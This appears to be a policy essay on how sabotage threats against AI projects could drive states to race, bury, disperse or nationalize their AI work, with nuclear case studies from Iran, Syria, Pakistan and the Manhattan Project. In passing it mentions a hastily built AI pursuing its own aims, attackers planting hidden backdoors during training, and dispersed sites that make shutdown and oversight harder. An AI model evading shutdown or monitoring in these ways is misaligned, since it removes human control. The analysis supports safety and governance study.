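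Iran has mostly relied on hardening its nuclear sites. By 2009 it had dug an enrichment plant into a mountain at Fordow, near Qom. Around the same time, Stuxnet, a computer worm that experts widely attribute to the United States and Israel, wrecked roughly 1,000 of the 9,000 centrifuges at Iran's main plant at Natanz. Iran replaced them within months, and its stock of enriched uranium kept growing. Because Stuxnet was covert, it could not frighten Iran into hurrying until someone discovered it. Secret sabotage can slow a program without the side effects of a threat, but it cannot deter anyone while it stays secret.

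Later sabotage was obvious. In July 2020 an explosion destroyed a hall at Natanz where Iran assembled centrifuges, and Iran announced that it would build a replacement inside a nearby mountain. In April 2021 another explosion cut the plant's power, and within days Iran said it would enrich uranium to 60 percent, most of the way to the roughly 90 percent used in weapons. This sped up Iran's nuclear program, but it was also a bargaining move, since Iran was negotiating over sanctions at the time.

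Israel and the United States then bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. *Iran's real fortification at Pickaxe Mountain is doubt* (Croucher, 2026) recounts that a leaked American intelligence assessment put the setback at a few months, while the Pentagon's spokesman later said one to two years. Israel also killed at least 14 nuclear scientists, according to *Twice Bombed, Still Nuclear* (Gerami, 2026). Inspectors last verified a stockpile of 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, enough for as many as ten weapons if enriched further. Gerami argues that the bombing has made the stockpile harder to find.

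A second and larger war began on February 28, 2026, and the attackers hit nuclear facilities again. By November the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, still could not visit the sites bombed in 2025. As a result, it does not know exactly where Iran's new enrichment plant at Isfahan is or whether the plant holds nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Iran told the agency about the plant on June 12, 2025, and inspectors planned to visit the next day, but the bombing started that morning. Iran says it cannot discuss inspections while the American president is publicly threatening its nuclear sites, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026).

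Iran has kept digging at a site near Natanz that foreign analysts call Pickaxe Mountain. The Jerusalem Post's *Iran's Pickaxe Mountain sees construction surge as US weighs underground strikes* reports that building there has sped up. The site's halls are at least 100 meters underground, deeper than the roughly 60 meters that America's heaviest bunker-busting bomb can reportedly reach. American and Israeli officials believe that Iran moved thousands of centrifuges there after the 2025 strikes, but six years of satellite pictures neither confirm nor refute this.

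There is no public evidence that Iran has made a weapon, and there are no reliable figures for how its nuclear staff and budget have changed. Al-Monitor's *Could Iran’s nuclear ambitions harden as war escalates?* (2026) suggests that Iran's case for building one may be growing. The attacks have clearly led Iran to bury its nuclear sites deeper and allow less outside inspection. They have also left Iran without most of its enrichment capacity, and a government fighting for survival may respond differently from one threatened in peacetime.

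### When attacks slow a program or end it

Syria is the most favorable example for the attacker. In September 2007 Israel destroyed a reactor that Syria was secretly building at al-Kibar. Syria cleared away the ruins, put up another building and never resumed the project. The project's staff and budget remain unknown, and it could hardly have become more secret, since Syria never admitted that it had been building a reactor. The civil war that began in 2011 makes it impossible to know what Syria would have done with more time.

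Kreps and Fuhrmann, in *Attacking the Atom*, studied attacks on nuclear programs since 1941. Their 2012 article, *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities*, summarizes the results and says that some attacks did hinder the target. Israel succeeded in Iraq and Syria partly because each country had put its facilities in one place. Attacks also made suppliers wary. France refused to help Iraq's nuclear program after the Osirak raid, and Iraq could not easily do without France. Kreps and Fuhrmann warned that Iran was different because its sites were scattered, some were possibly secret, and it had enough experts of its own to rebuild fairly quickly.

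The stage a program has reached may explain why the cases differ. The Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, a 2011 brief by Braut-Hegghammer, proposes that an attack is most likely to discourage a state at the beginning, when rebuilding looks too expensive. A state that has mastered the technology has less to rebuild and more people with a stake in continuing, so an attack may speed it up. For states in between, an attack could have either effect. Braut-Hegghammer offers this as a plausible hypothesis, and there are too few cases to establish it. If it is right, attacks on American and Chinese AI projects would be likely to backfire, since both countries have thousands of experienced engineers and many data centers. Their weak point is chips, because few factories can make the most advanced ones. A country that lost its chips and its supplier at the same time would be closer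 to Iraq's position than to Iran's.

These cases are also better evidence about attacks than about threats. Only China was threatened but not attacked, and Iraq's program kept drifting during two years of sabotage until the destruction of its reactor changed Saddam's mind. The cases also don't measure the effect on safety work, which requires other evidence, such as the accidents in the Soviet weapons program.

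### Whether a finished AI system would protect its owner

A working nuclear bomb gives a country some protection because a few such bombs can destroy cities and because other countries can detect the test. The equivalent in AI is much less clear.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, write that leaders might hope a superintelligence could speed up all military research and perhaps produce a "superweapon", such as a missile defense good enough to remove a rival's ability to strike back. The owner of such a defense would have little to fear from missiles aimed at its data centers. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, doubts that even a superintelligence could easily overcome a nuclear arsenal. A country can cut its nuclear command systems off from outside networks, and an attempt to disable every warhead could miss dozens.

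But a state can be safe from sabotage without dominating a nuclear rival if it can make sabotage fail or make it pointless. An advanced AI system might protect its owner against cyberattacks fairly early by finding and repairing weaknesses in the owner's networks. Protection from missiles would take much longer because factories would still have to build the interceptors after they were designed. A government could therefore remain exposed to physical attack for a year or more after finishing its system. In that case, as in the model from the previous section, it would have little reason to cut its testing short unless it valued a few extra months of use.

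The owner might not know when it had become safe. Delaney points out that there is no single threshold at which a country gets superintelligence and with it supremacy. Supremacy depends on the gap between the two sides, which can open slowly. *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, by Wildeford and Delaney, adds that gradual progress leaves the attacker with no obvious moment to act. A defender of MAIM replied in the comments that there is one clear line, the start of fully automated AI research, which would probably take months and which rivals could detect and disrupt. If so, the attacker can tell when to act, but the owner still cannot tell when it will be safe from attack and may go on hurrying from one generation of models to the next.

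To be deterred, a rival also has to believe that the project is protected. China's nuclear test showed other countries that it had the bomb. An AI developer could demonstrate a new capability, but a demonstration impressive enough to deter an attack might also show the rival what to fear, and would invite an attack if it came too soon. The developer could instead keep quiet and rely on its defenses, but a rival that does not know about them might attack anyway.

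Haste undermines this kind of protection in a way it did not for nuclear weapons. A hurriedly built bomb may fail to explode, but a hurriedly built AI system may also pursue aims of its own. An AI system protects its owner only if it does what the owner wants, and a state that cut safety work to finish sooner would be relying for its defense on a system it had hardly tested. Delaney adds that an attacker might plant hidden flaws in a model during training, or merely claim to have done so, which could make the owner hesitate to use it for anything sensitive. Checking for such flaws takes up some of the time that the developer is trying to save by racing.

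Finishing first could also make a country more dangerous to others. Burdette and Demelash judge that preventive war over AGI is unlikely, but that a country is more likely to start one to preserve a monopoly than to prevent one. If they are right, the country that comes second has more to fear after its rival finishes than before, so it has a reason to hurry even if nobody has threatened it yet.

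These doubts weaken the case for racing, but leaders who expect a finished AI system to make them safe from attack will still race, even if they are wrong.

### The cost and delay of putting data centers underground

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that hardening would hardly work for a project of the size they have in mind, although it looks safer for everyone because it does not require a state to skip any tests. No one can currently defend a data center above ground against hypersonic missiles, so a state would have to bury it. They estimate that construction would take three to five times as long as usual, adding several years, and that total spending would reach several hundred billion dollars, some of which could otherwise have gone to chips. Cooling the world's largest supercomputer underground is also a hard engineering problem. If the next model needs ten times as many chips, enlarging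 the bunker may be prohibitively difficult.

Burial would also protect against only some threats. An insider or a hacker can get into an underground site, saboteurs can interfere with its construction, and a rival can threaten something else that the state values. Croucher notes that an underground plant such as Pickaxe Mountain also needs power, air, people and deliveries, all of which can be attacked. A large data center would be more vulnerable than a centrifuge hall to such attacks, because it uses an enormous amount of electricity and has to get rid of the heat. An attacker that could not reach the chips might still cut the power lines.

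Wildeford and Delaney reply that a sufficiently motivated state could still race ahead by putting military AI work underground or in other well-defended places and rebuilding what it lost. Delaney gives about 60 percent odds that the United States would back down if China attacked its AI projects, which leaves a substantial chance that it would keep racing. The history of nuclear programs supports their point about motivation. Iraq paid for a vast secret program in the middle of a war, and Iran has spent years digging underground facilities despite sanctions and bombing.

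The cost is probably a smaller obstacle than the delay. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the Manhattan Project, which built the first American atomic bombs, used 0.4 percent of the country's economic output. The same share today would be more than $100 billion a year, so a few years of spending at that rate would cover several hundred billion. A delay of several years is much more serious when the leading country may be less than a year ahead. Delaney also argues that the effort of defending American projects could give China time to catch up.

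Hardening would not necessarily slow the race and leave more time for safety, because a developer can keep working above ground while its bunker is under construction and may finish before the bunker is ready. In the invented example from the previous section, the attack risk above ground is 0.05 a month. Suppose that moving into the bunker would reduce it to 0.01. If the bunker is ready within about seven months after the AI is built, the developer does best to keep testing until it can move and then continue underground, testing for 11.8 months in all and accepting an accident risk of 4.8 percent. If the bunker takes longer, the developer does better to stop testing after 4.6 months, accept an accident risk of 20 percent and never use the bunker.

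| When the bunker is ready, counted from the end of building | Months of safety work | Accident risk accepted |
|---|---|---|
| At once | 11.8 | 4.8% |
| After 6 months | 11.8 | 4.8% |
| After 8 months | 4.6 | 20% |
| Never | 4.6 | 20% |

*Invented figures, with a0 = 0.5, k = 0.2 and L = 0. The attack risk is 0.05 a month above ground and 0.01 in the bunker.*

Protection therefore more than doubles the safety work if it arrives in time, but adds none if it arrives a little late. If burial takes several extra years, a state that starts only when it feels threatened will probably be too late, and its remaining option will be speed. The MAIM paper's argument about cost makes sabotage threats more credible, but it also makes the more dangerous kind of racing more likely.

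Cheaper measures could change this. Guards, stricter control of staff access and better network security take months instead of years, and they address covert and cyber operations, which a rival is more likely to try than a missile strike. Several of these measures also help safety. Spreading the computers over many sites is another alternative to burying them, but it has its own safety problems.

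### Why hardening can bring the attack forward

A rival that sees an AI project building a bunker knows that its own chance to attack is running out. Suppose the rival thinks the project has a 50% chance of becoming dangerous, and expects to know in a year whether it will. Letting a dangerous project go ahead would do the rival 100 units of harm. An attack would do it 30 units of harm, mostly through retaliation, and would have an 80% chance of success.

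Attacking now would prevent an expected loss of 40 at a cost of 30, for a net gain of 10. Waiting is worth more, because the rival can then attack only if the project turns out to be dangerous. There is an even chance of that, and the attack would bring a net gain of 50, so waiting is worth 25 on average. Now suppose that a bunker will be ready within the year and will cut an attack's chance of success to one in five. An attack after that would prevent an expected loss of only 20 and still cost 30, so the rival would not make it. Waiting is then worth nothing, and the rival does best to attack at once, even though the project may not be dangerous.

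Hendrycks and colleagues write that even rumors of hardening could make rivals fear a dash for dominance, and they want states to agree not to fortify their largest data centers. Their model is the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their own missile defenses so that neither could expect to survive a nuclear war unharmed. A similar agreement on data centers would keep rivals from feeling rushed, but each state would have to stay exposed to attack for as long as the standoff lasted. The risk of attack would keep shortening safety work unless both sides trusted the agreement enough to ignore that risk.

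Iran's digging at Pickaxe Mountain has helped make the site a possible target for the next US strikes, though it cannot have caused the hostility between the two countries, which is much older. Al-Monitor's *Iran’s Pickaxe mountain tests limits of Trump’s military options* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the Pentagon hurried to test munitions that might reach deeper than its existing bombs. In late November President Trump named the mountain as the target if the United States struck Iran again, as The Jerusalem Post's *Pickaxe Mountain will be target if US strikes Iran again* reports. Croucher argues that Iran's best protection there is doubt about what is inside and whether an attack would succeed. This doubt also hurts Iran, because nobody outside can confirm that the site is harmless.

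Whether hardening a project provokes an attack therefore depends heavily on timing. In the example above, the bunker provokes an attack because it appears when the rival already sees an even chance of danger. If the rival thought the chance was only one in five, attacking at once would prevent an expected loss of 16 but cause the rival a loss of 30, so it would not attack. A state that protects its project early, before its systems frighten anyone, runs less risk of provoking an attack and is more likely to have the protection ready when the long tests begin.

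## Dispersing and hiding computers and model weights

A government that cannot bury its AI project in time can spread it out instead, so that no single strike would end it. It can easily have a copy of the model weights on storage drives in another city within a day, but to spread out the computers it must build more data centers, each with its own power and cooling, and train a model across them.

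After a strike on its only data center, a state that has a backup copy of its model weights can resume work when it finds other chips. Without a backup, it has to start again. Computers at several sites let the work continue without a break, but they cost far more than keeping a backup drive in a vault.

### More copies survive, and more copies can leak

A single site is an obvious target, but it has only one fence, one staff and one set of network connections to secure, and inspectors know where to go. Each extra site gives thieves more employees to bribe and another network to break into.

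Suppose that each of *n* sites holds a full copy of the weights, and that thieves have a chance *q* of getting the copy at any one site, whatever happens at the others. They fail everywhere with a chance of (1 − q)^n, so the chance that they get at least one copy is

1 − (1 − q)^n.

If *n* sites each hold a copy of the model weights, and a strike destroys each site independently with probability *p*, at least one copy survives with probability 1 − *p*^*n*.

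| Sites with a copy | At least one copy survives a strike | Thieves get a copy, if q = 1% | Thieves get a copy, if q = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1% | 5% |
| 5 | 97% | 4.9% | 23% |
| 20 | over 99.9% | 18% | 64% |

*Invented figures, with p = 50%.*

Five copies give nearly all the protection against a strike that dispersal can offer. Going from five to 20 raises the chance that at least one copy survives by about three percentage points, but if each site has a 5 percent chance of theft (q = 5%), it almost triples the chance that at least one copy is stolen. To keep that chance at 5 percent with 20 sites, the state would have to cut the risk at each site to about 0.26 percent, nearly 20 times lower than the risk allowed at a single site. A state that disperses its project in a hurry is more likely to spread its guards thinner than to achieve that reduction.

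The formula overstates the danger if every site shares the same weakness. If one dishonest administrator has access to all 20 sites, for example, the thefts are not independent, and 20 sites may be only slightly riskier than one.

A state can also encrypt a backup and split it across five sites so that the pieces from any two restore the whole. Thieves then have to rob two sites, which happens 2.3 percent of the time if q is 5 percent, and the backup still survives a strike 81 percent of the time. This works only for backups, because a model in use needs its weights in readable form in the computers' memory. Thieves can therefore steal the whole model from any single site that runs it.

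Theft matters for safety because the thief gets a powerful system without the developer's supervision and can strip out its safeguards. Theft may also make an attack less likely, because a rival that can steal the system has less reason to bomb it. A defender of MAIM, replying to Wildeford and Delaney in the comments, counts stealing weights as arguably a form of sabotage, since it narrows the gap between the two sides. But even if theft prevents a strike, it creates another copy of a system that may be badly tested.

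Spreading a project's computers across many sites makes the project harder to destroy, but also harder to shut down. If each of 20 sites had an independent 1 percent chance of failing to carry out a shutdown order, there would be an 18 percent chance that at least one kept running. The designers also have to decide what a site should do when it loses contact with headquarters. If it stops, an attacker can halt the whole project by cutting cables, but if it carries on, a model may run for days with few people watching. A government that expects an attack has a strong reason to let disconnected sites keep running.

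Dispersal may still help safety work by reducing the pressure to hurry. In the invented example used earlier, the developer tests for 4.6 months if an attack would end the project, and for 11.8 months if four-fifths of the project's value would survive. Supervising many sites probably makes each month of safety work less productive, but productivity would have to fall from 0.2 to 0.04 before the developer accepted as much accident risk as in the first case. The main safety arguments against dispersal are therefore the risks of theft and of losing track of copies, which the example leaves out.

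### How far apart one training run can be

In ordinary training, the chips exchange corrections to the weights after every step, so one broken machine can hold up the rest. DiLoCo, a method from Google DeepMind, lets each site train its own copy of the model for many steps before sending its changes to a central program, which merges them and sends the result back.

Google's latest version also removes most of the waiting. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google trained a model with 12 billion parameters (the learned numbers in the weights) across four American regions. The links between them carried 2 to 5 gigabits per second, about what existing connections between data centers can provide. In a simulation with eight data centers, the method needed 0.84 gigabits per second, compared with 198 for conventional training. Models trained with the new method scored 64.1 percent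 on standard tests, and conventionally trained models scored 64.4 percent.

The method also works well when machines fail. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush, Donchev and colleagues, 2026) simulated 1.2 million chips that each failed about once a year. With the chips split into eight groups, the system did useful work 88 percent of the time, compared with 58 percent for a conventional system that could drop broken parts and keep running. Training can continue while only one group is reporting, and a group that returns after a long failure copies the current state from another.

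A state expecting a strike would want these features, although Google's stated reasons for them are to cope with hardware faults and use idle chips. But each group holds its own copy of the model, so eight groups at eight sites would mean eight places to steal it. The simulated failures were also random, whereas an attacker would pick its targets and might choose the central program, which keeps the master copy of the weights and merges each group's changes.

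Thieves could steal model weights over the links between sites. A trillion parameters stored as 16-bit numbers would pass through a 5-gigabit-per-second connection in under an hour. A site that trains alone can manage with a much slower connection to the outside, but a site that trains with others has to send large files constantly, which would make a theft harder to spot.

Distance is becoming less of an obstacle to training across dispersed sites. *A Link Budget for Learning* (Reddy, 2026) simulated training over 1,000 kilometers of optical fiber and found that sending 5 bits per number instead of 16 tripled the rate of updates. At 5 bits per number, a single wavelength of light could carry an update for a trillion-parameter model in about six seconds. The 5-bit figure comes from a toy model with 22,000 parameters, so it may not hold for a large one. Missing 2 percent of the exchanges between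 sites did little harm to the toy model. When sites missed 20 to 25 percent in long outages, as they might in a war, its final error rose by about 16 percent.

In the published results, Douillard, Rush and colleagues matched conventional training on models of up to 9 billion parameters, but leading models are much bigger. Still, their method did relatively better as models grew, and nothing in the results suggests a barrier just above 9 billion.

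Splitting a project among a few large sites does not hide it, however. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes a possible 10-gigawatt training run over a dozen sites spanning thousands of kilometers. Each site would draw more than 800 megawatts on average, as much as a large power station produces. Epoch AI also uses satellite images and permits to track the construction of such sites in a public database, *AI data centers*, and a rival's intelligence service can presumably learn more.

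To really hide its computers, a project would need to spread them across hundreds or thousands of small sites, and training done that way has been far smaller in scale than leading projects. Epoch AI found that the largest models trained over the ordinary internet had used about one-thousandth as much computing as leading models of the time, such as xAI's Grok 4.

Developers can evade monitoring without hiding completely. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* describes the worry that governments will lose track of who has enough computing power to train a leading model. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, notes that a developer could arrange its hardware to escape registration and monitoring rules, which usually assume large, detectable clusters. A state that scattered its computers to hide them from an enemy would also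 hide them from its own safety inspectors unless it told them the locations, and each person it told would make the sites harder to keep secret.

### What the strikes in the Gulf destroyed

The Iranian attacks of March 2026 are the best evidence of what happens to dispersed data centers in a war. According to Georgia Tech's *Why Iran Targeted Amazon Data Centers*, this was the first time a country had deliberately targeted commercial data centers in wartime. The attacks damaged three Amazon Web Services sites. Two in the United Arab Emirates took direct hits, and a drone landed near the third, in Bahrain, according to a company statement quoted by Fortune (2026).

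AWS had already spread its machines across "availability zones", separate data centers within each region that back each other up after a fire or a power cut. *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* (Christian, 2026) describes how the strikes knocked out two of the three zones in the UAE at once and damaged one in Bahrain. Customers who had relied on nearby backups lost service, including several large banks and the ride-hailing company Careem. AWS told them to restore their systems from remote copies and move outside the Middle East. Some could not legally move because national rules required them to keep their data inside the country.

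Further strikes followed, and cruise missiles later hit the Bahrain site, which Iranian state media said was "destroyed", according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. In mid-September AWS announced that it could not recover data held only in Bahrain or only in one of the three UAE zones. InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026) reports that the damage in Bahrain had spread over several zones and exceeded what the backup system was designed to withstand. *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) adds that most customers had resumed work in other regions using backups or data they could still reach.

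A few distant copies of model weights are safer than many copies close together. The survival column in the table above assumes that each site survives or is lost independently of the others, which was clearly not the case in the Gulf. Copies of the weights do not replace lost computers, however. Six months after the first strikes, AWS was still replacing equipment and had no date for restoring service.

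The episode is less informative about how an attacker would target a particular AI project. The Georgia Tech article notes that Iran fired thousands of missiles and drones at the UAE and Bahrain, and suggests that the data centers may have been hit because they were easy targets. A state trying to stop a training run would need to know which buildings the run depended on.

Analysts drew different conclusions about where data centers should go. Brookings thinks each one's location should depend on the work it does. Computers that answer users' questions benefit from being near those users, while training depends much less on location and can stay somewhere safer. Air defenses and reinforced construction may not stop a long campaign of attacks by cheap drones or protect the surrounding power supply, and no agreement with a host country can guarantee a site's physical safety. Its paper mostly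 sets out questions for later research, so it does not say which systems should stay in the United States.

In *Data Center Warfare*, a June 2026 essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point, Jason Vogt and Nina Kollars of the US Naval War College warn that the largest data center sites, or "megacampuses," concentrate enormous economic and military value in a few fixed places. American examples include an 11-gigawatt site in Texas and a 7.2-gigawatt one in Montana. Vogt and Kollars think that being inside the United States or China protects these sites from all but the most aggressive attacks, but that military planners still need to prepare for sabotage, cyberattacks and conventional strikes. They want commanders to treat data centers as key terrain but do not call for breaking up the campuses.

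*When the Cloud Becomes a Target* (Amoah, Bazilian and Matisek, 2026) urges governments to prioritize geographic dispersion. Dispersion would directly undercut MAIM, which needs AI projects to stay vulnerable. The MAIM defender who answered Wildeford and Delaney suggests that states might agree to keep their computers centralized even if technology no longer required it. Such an agreement would make projects easier to inspect and shut down, but it has the same drawback as a ban on fortifying data centers.

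### Spreading out for electricity or for fear

AI companies were spreading out their computers well before anyone bombed a data center, mainly because one place could not supply enough power. According to *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), the largest training runs already needed more than 100 megawatts and were projected to need 5 gigawatts or more by 2030. Several companies used more than one data center for a run, as Google DeepMind did to train its first Gemini model. In 2024 the research company SemiAnalysis reported that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were carrying out plans to train across several campuses because of construction times, permits and power.

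Companies disperse their computers largely for financial reasons. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) estimates that a year's delay costs a 100-megawatt American data center more than $500 million over its life, which is more than it would lose if its electricity price doubled. A company facing that loss builds wherever it can connect to the grid soonest. If that means building at five sites, its project ends up dispersed, even though nobody designed it to survive an attack.

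Selling AI to the public also spreads copies of the weights, since each data center that serves users needs one. A developer's strongest unreleased system, which a rival would most want to steal or destroy, may exist in far fewer places.

Fear of attack can also appear as an ordinary business cost, which makes it harder to tell whether a company is acting out of fear or to save money. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite an estimate that the price of war insurance in the Gulf rose nineteen-fold, to $5 million for $100 million of cover. A company that leaves the region because of the premium is responding to the danger, even if it records the move only as a saving. Clearer signs of fear would be spare sites that make no commercial sense, secrecy about locations, or a move to places where it takes longer to get power.

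The UAE comes closest. It had planned a 5-gigawatt AI campus covering 26 square kilometers in Abu Dhabi, led by G42, an AI company controlled by the country's national security adviser. In April, Iran's armed forces issued a video naming the campus's first phase as a possible target, with a map and the caption "Nothing stays hidden from our sight". The project will now probably become a network of data centers across the country, according to Reuters' sources in *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (The Straits Times, 2026). Officials are also considering air defenses and putting some facilities underground or inside mountains.

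All the sources were anonymous, and Reuters could not tell how close the plan was to being final. G42 said work was progressing as planned. The first phase is expected to stay where it is, with some added protection. The UAE is reacting to a war with a neighbor that fires at airports and hotels, so its plans do not show how a state would respond to a threat aimed specifically at its AI.

There is no public sign that any American or Chinese developer has split up a training project because it feared an attack. The American megacampuses suggest that developers there are concentrating their computers instead. Epoch AI expected developers to build sites of several gigawatts before turning to widely separated ones, and the projects that Vogt and Kollars list are consistent with this. But outsiders couldn't see a secret backup of the weights, so the lack of public signs is much stronger evidence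 against dispersed computers than against hidden copies of the weights.

### Pakistan's warheads

Pakistan is a clearer case of a state that reportedly scattered and hid something valuable to protect it. In November 2001 The Washington Post reported that within two days of the September 11 attacks, Pakistan had begun moving nuclear weapons components to at least six secret new locations because it feared strikes on its nuclear sites. The fear returned in May 2011, when American special forces flew deep into Pakistan and killed Osama bin Laden without warning the government.

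Jeffrey Goldberg and Marc Ambinder reported in The Atlantic later that year that Pakistan had responded by moving its weapons and components around more often. Many of its leaders thought the United States might try to seize the arsenal. According to the article, the military often used ordinary-looking vans with no visible defenses in normal traffic, because armored convoys would attract attention. Some of the vans reportedly carried complete weapons. Pakistan rejected the report, which relied heavily on unnamed officials.

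If the account is right, Pakistan gave up protection against thieves and militants on its own roads to protect itself against a foreign army. No explicit threat was needed, since a raid on an unrelated target was enough to cause alarm. There is no public evidence that a warhead was stolen or involved in an accident, so the case shows a state accepting more risk but not a resulting disaster.

Some of these risks are smaller for an AI project, and others are larger. Computers are much harder to hide than warheads because a data center doesn't fit in a van, can't keep moving, and needs a large power supply. Model weights are much easier to hide, but they can be copied. Moving warheads doesn't change how many there are, so their owner can discover a theft by counting them. Someone who steals a model by copying it leaves the original in place, so the owner may not find out until the thief uses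 the copy.

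## Military and intelligence takeover of threatened AI projects

Pakistan's army could disperse its warheads because it already owned them. But the most advanced American AI systems belong to companies, so a government that wants to guard or hide them first needs some control over people who don't work for it. Takeovers vary in degree, and a company can lose most of its control over a project while still owning it.

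### From security advice to a state-run project

In the mildest form of takeover, intelligence agencies warn a company about foreign spies, vet its staff and help it guard its buildings. The company still decides what to build and when to release it. But once a job requires a security clearance, officials can take a researcher off the work by withdrawing the clearance.

A company can, at least in principle, refuse a classified contract. If it accepts, it builds or adapts a system for a government customer, and much of what it learns becomes secret. Staff need permission to publish, and colleagues without clearances may not know that the work exists.

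The US government can legally compel companies to cooperate. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president make companies accept defense orders and fill them ahead of other work. Export law lets the government decide which foreigners may receive a technology, including foreign employees of the company that made it.

In the most complete form of takeover, the state owns the computers and commands the staff. An American president probably couldn't do this by decree. When Harry Truman seized the country's steel mills in 1952 to avert a strike during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled that he had no power to do so without Congress. But Congress could pass a law authorizing a takeover, or the government could start its own project and hire the researchers away.

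A threat of attack pushes a government toward more control over AI projects because companies cannot defend themselves against a state. A company can hire guards and encrypt its files, but it cannot shoot down a missile, spy on a foreign general staff or threaten to retaliate. A government that does these things to protect a data center will want some control over how the company runs it.

The threat of sabotage also makes ordinary business information militarily sensitive. A rival that learns where a project keeps its backup weights can target those too, and a published test score may show how close the project is to the point at which the rival plans to strike. Outside safety researchers need much of the same information. A government worried only about theft might just improve security, but one worried about sabotage also has a reason to hide the project's progress.

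### Arguments over a single national project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for central control in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected the US government to end up running some kind of AGI project by 2027 or 2028, probably through contracts like those it has with arms makers. He argued that keeping secrets would help safety by preserving a country's lead, part of which it could use for alignment research. It would not have that time if a rival stole every advance.

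The brothers Jeremie and Edouard Harris, who advise on AI and national security, wrote *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) after interviewing more than 100 specialists. They judge that the Chinese state has almost certainly penetrated every leading American laboratory. Intelligence professionals told them it was a real possibility that China would notice when an American laboratory got close to superintelligence and steal what it needed to catch up. China would then sabotage the laboratory in ways it could deny, while its own companies finished developing superintelligence.

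If that sequence is realistic, racing to invulnerability fails unless security comes first, because the faster laboratory's work would mostly benefit the rival that steals it. The brothers doubt that companies will pay for that security unprompted. A former OpenAI researcher told them that companies risk only a minor penalty for poor security but could fall behind if they spend heavily on it. The researcher called this a guess, but companies do have an incentive to underspend, since much of the harm from a theft would fall on the rest of the country.

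Harris and Harris leave open whether the government should nationalize the laboratories or put them under contract. They accept that superintelligence may be uncontrollable, and they accuse today's laboratories of cutting corners on control. Yet they would balance work on control against "an imperative for speed", and they want the American project to disrupt similar projects abroad from the start. An American takeover on those terms would threaten China with sabotage and give Beijing the same reasons to take over its own laboratories.

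Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang raise a similar objection to a government "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence. Such a project depends on rivals accepting permanent inferiority, or the risk of a disaster, without acting. They doubt rivals would, and note that Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, once proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union. But they don't want to keep the state out of AI altogether, since MAIM depends on governments.

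Forethought, a research organization in Oxford, tentatively argued against merging the West's AGI projects in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). A merger would end the race among Western companies, but its effect on the race with China is unclear. A single project might also be easier to guard, but China would try harder to break into it. Forethought worries most that whoever controlled the only project would have enormous power and no domestic competitor to check it.

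Much of the disagreement is about whether China's interference has already begun. If Chinese agents are already inside the laboratories, a takeover would provoke little additional theft. The evidence for deep infiltration comes from the public record of Chinese hacking and from anonymous interviews, and none of it shows Chinese sabotage of an American AI project.

### How compartments and dissent worked in the Manhattan Project

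The Manhattan Project is the usual model for a state-run effort. General Leslie Groves took charge of it in September 1942 and divided it into compartments so that people knew only what they needed for their jobs. In his memoir, *Now It Can Be Told* (1962), Groves called this "the very heart of security".

Compartmentalization nearly caused a serious accident at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, where most of the thousands of people separating uranium for the bomb did not know what they were making. The physicist Richard Feynman recounted in *Surely You're Joking, Mr. Feynman!* (1985) that Emilio Segrè, a colleague from the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, visited the plant and saw workers wheeling around a large container of uranium solution. The workers planned to handle the purified uranium the same way.

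The officers in charge knew roughly how much uranium a bomb needed and made sure the plant never held that much in one place. Nobody had told them that water slows neutrons down, and that slow neutrons can start a chain reaction in a far smaller amount, which would have released a lethal burst of radiation. Los Alamos sent Feynman to explain, with instructions to say that the laboratory could not take responsibility for safety unless the plant's staff knew how the danger arose. The officer in charge agreed after a few minutes' thought, and the engineers redesigned the plant.

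Feynman told this story decades later and may have embellished it, but the physics is right. Compartmentalization created the danger by keeping a basic fact from the people who needed it, and hid the danger until a visitor who knew the fact happened to walk through. Central command then fixed the problem very quickly, whereas in a group of competing companies Feynman might have had to persuade several boards.

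Los Alamos itself was more open. Its director, Robert Oppenheimer, insisted that scientists inside the fence be free to discuss one another's work. This openness helped them find mistakes, but it also helped Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who was passing the bomb's design to the Soviet Union. The University of California ran the laboratory under contract, and the Army dropped a plan to put the scientists in uniform after some of them objected.

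Early in the Manhattan Project, in 1942, Edward Teller raised the possibility that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Hans Bethe soon found this extremely unlikely, and he was right. But hardly anyone outside the project could check his reasoning before the first test in July 1945, even though everyone on Earth had a stake in it. Bethe could rely on well-tested physics, but an AI developer deciding whether a powerful system is safe has much less theory to go on, so it needs outside checking more.

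Secrecy also weakened dissent. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, had joined the project because he feared a German bomb, and he left in late 1944 after learning that Germany wasn't building one. Security officers told him not to discuss his reason for leaving with colleagues. The following July, 70 scientists in Chicago signed a petition by Leo Szilard asking Truman not to use the bomb on Japan without first making the surrender terms public. Szilard sent it through official channels, but Groves held on to it until August 1, and Truman probably never saw it. When Szilard tried to publish the petition soon after the war, the Army stopped him.

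Rotblat and Szilard were arguing about whether to build and use the bomb, and neither thought it would malfunction. But the same rules would apply to an engineer who thought an AI system was unsafe. The work and the secrecy both continued after the German threat had gone, which suggests that a government would not relax its control of an AI project just because a rival withdrew its threat.

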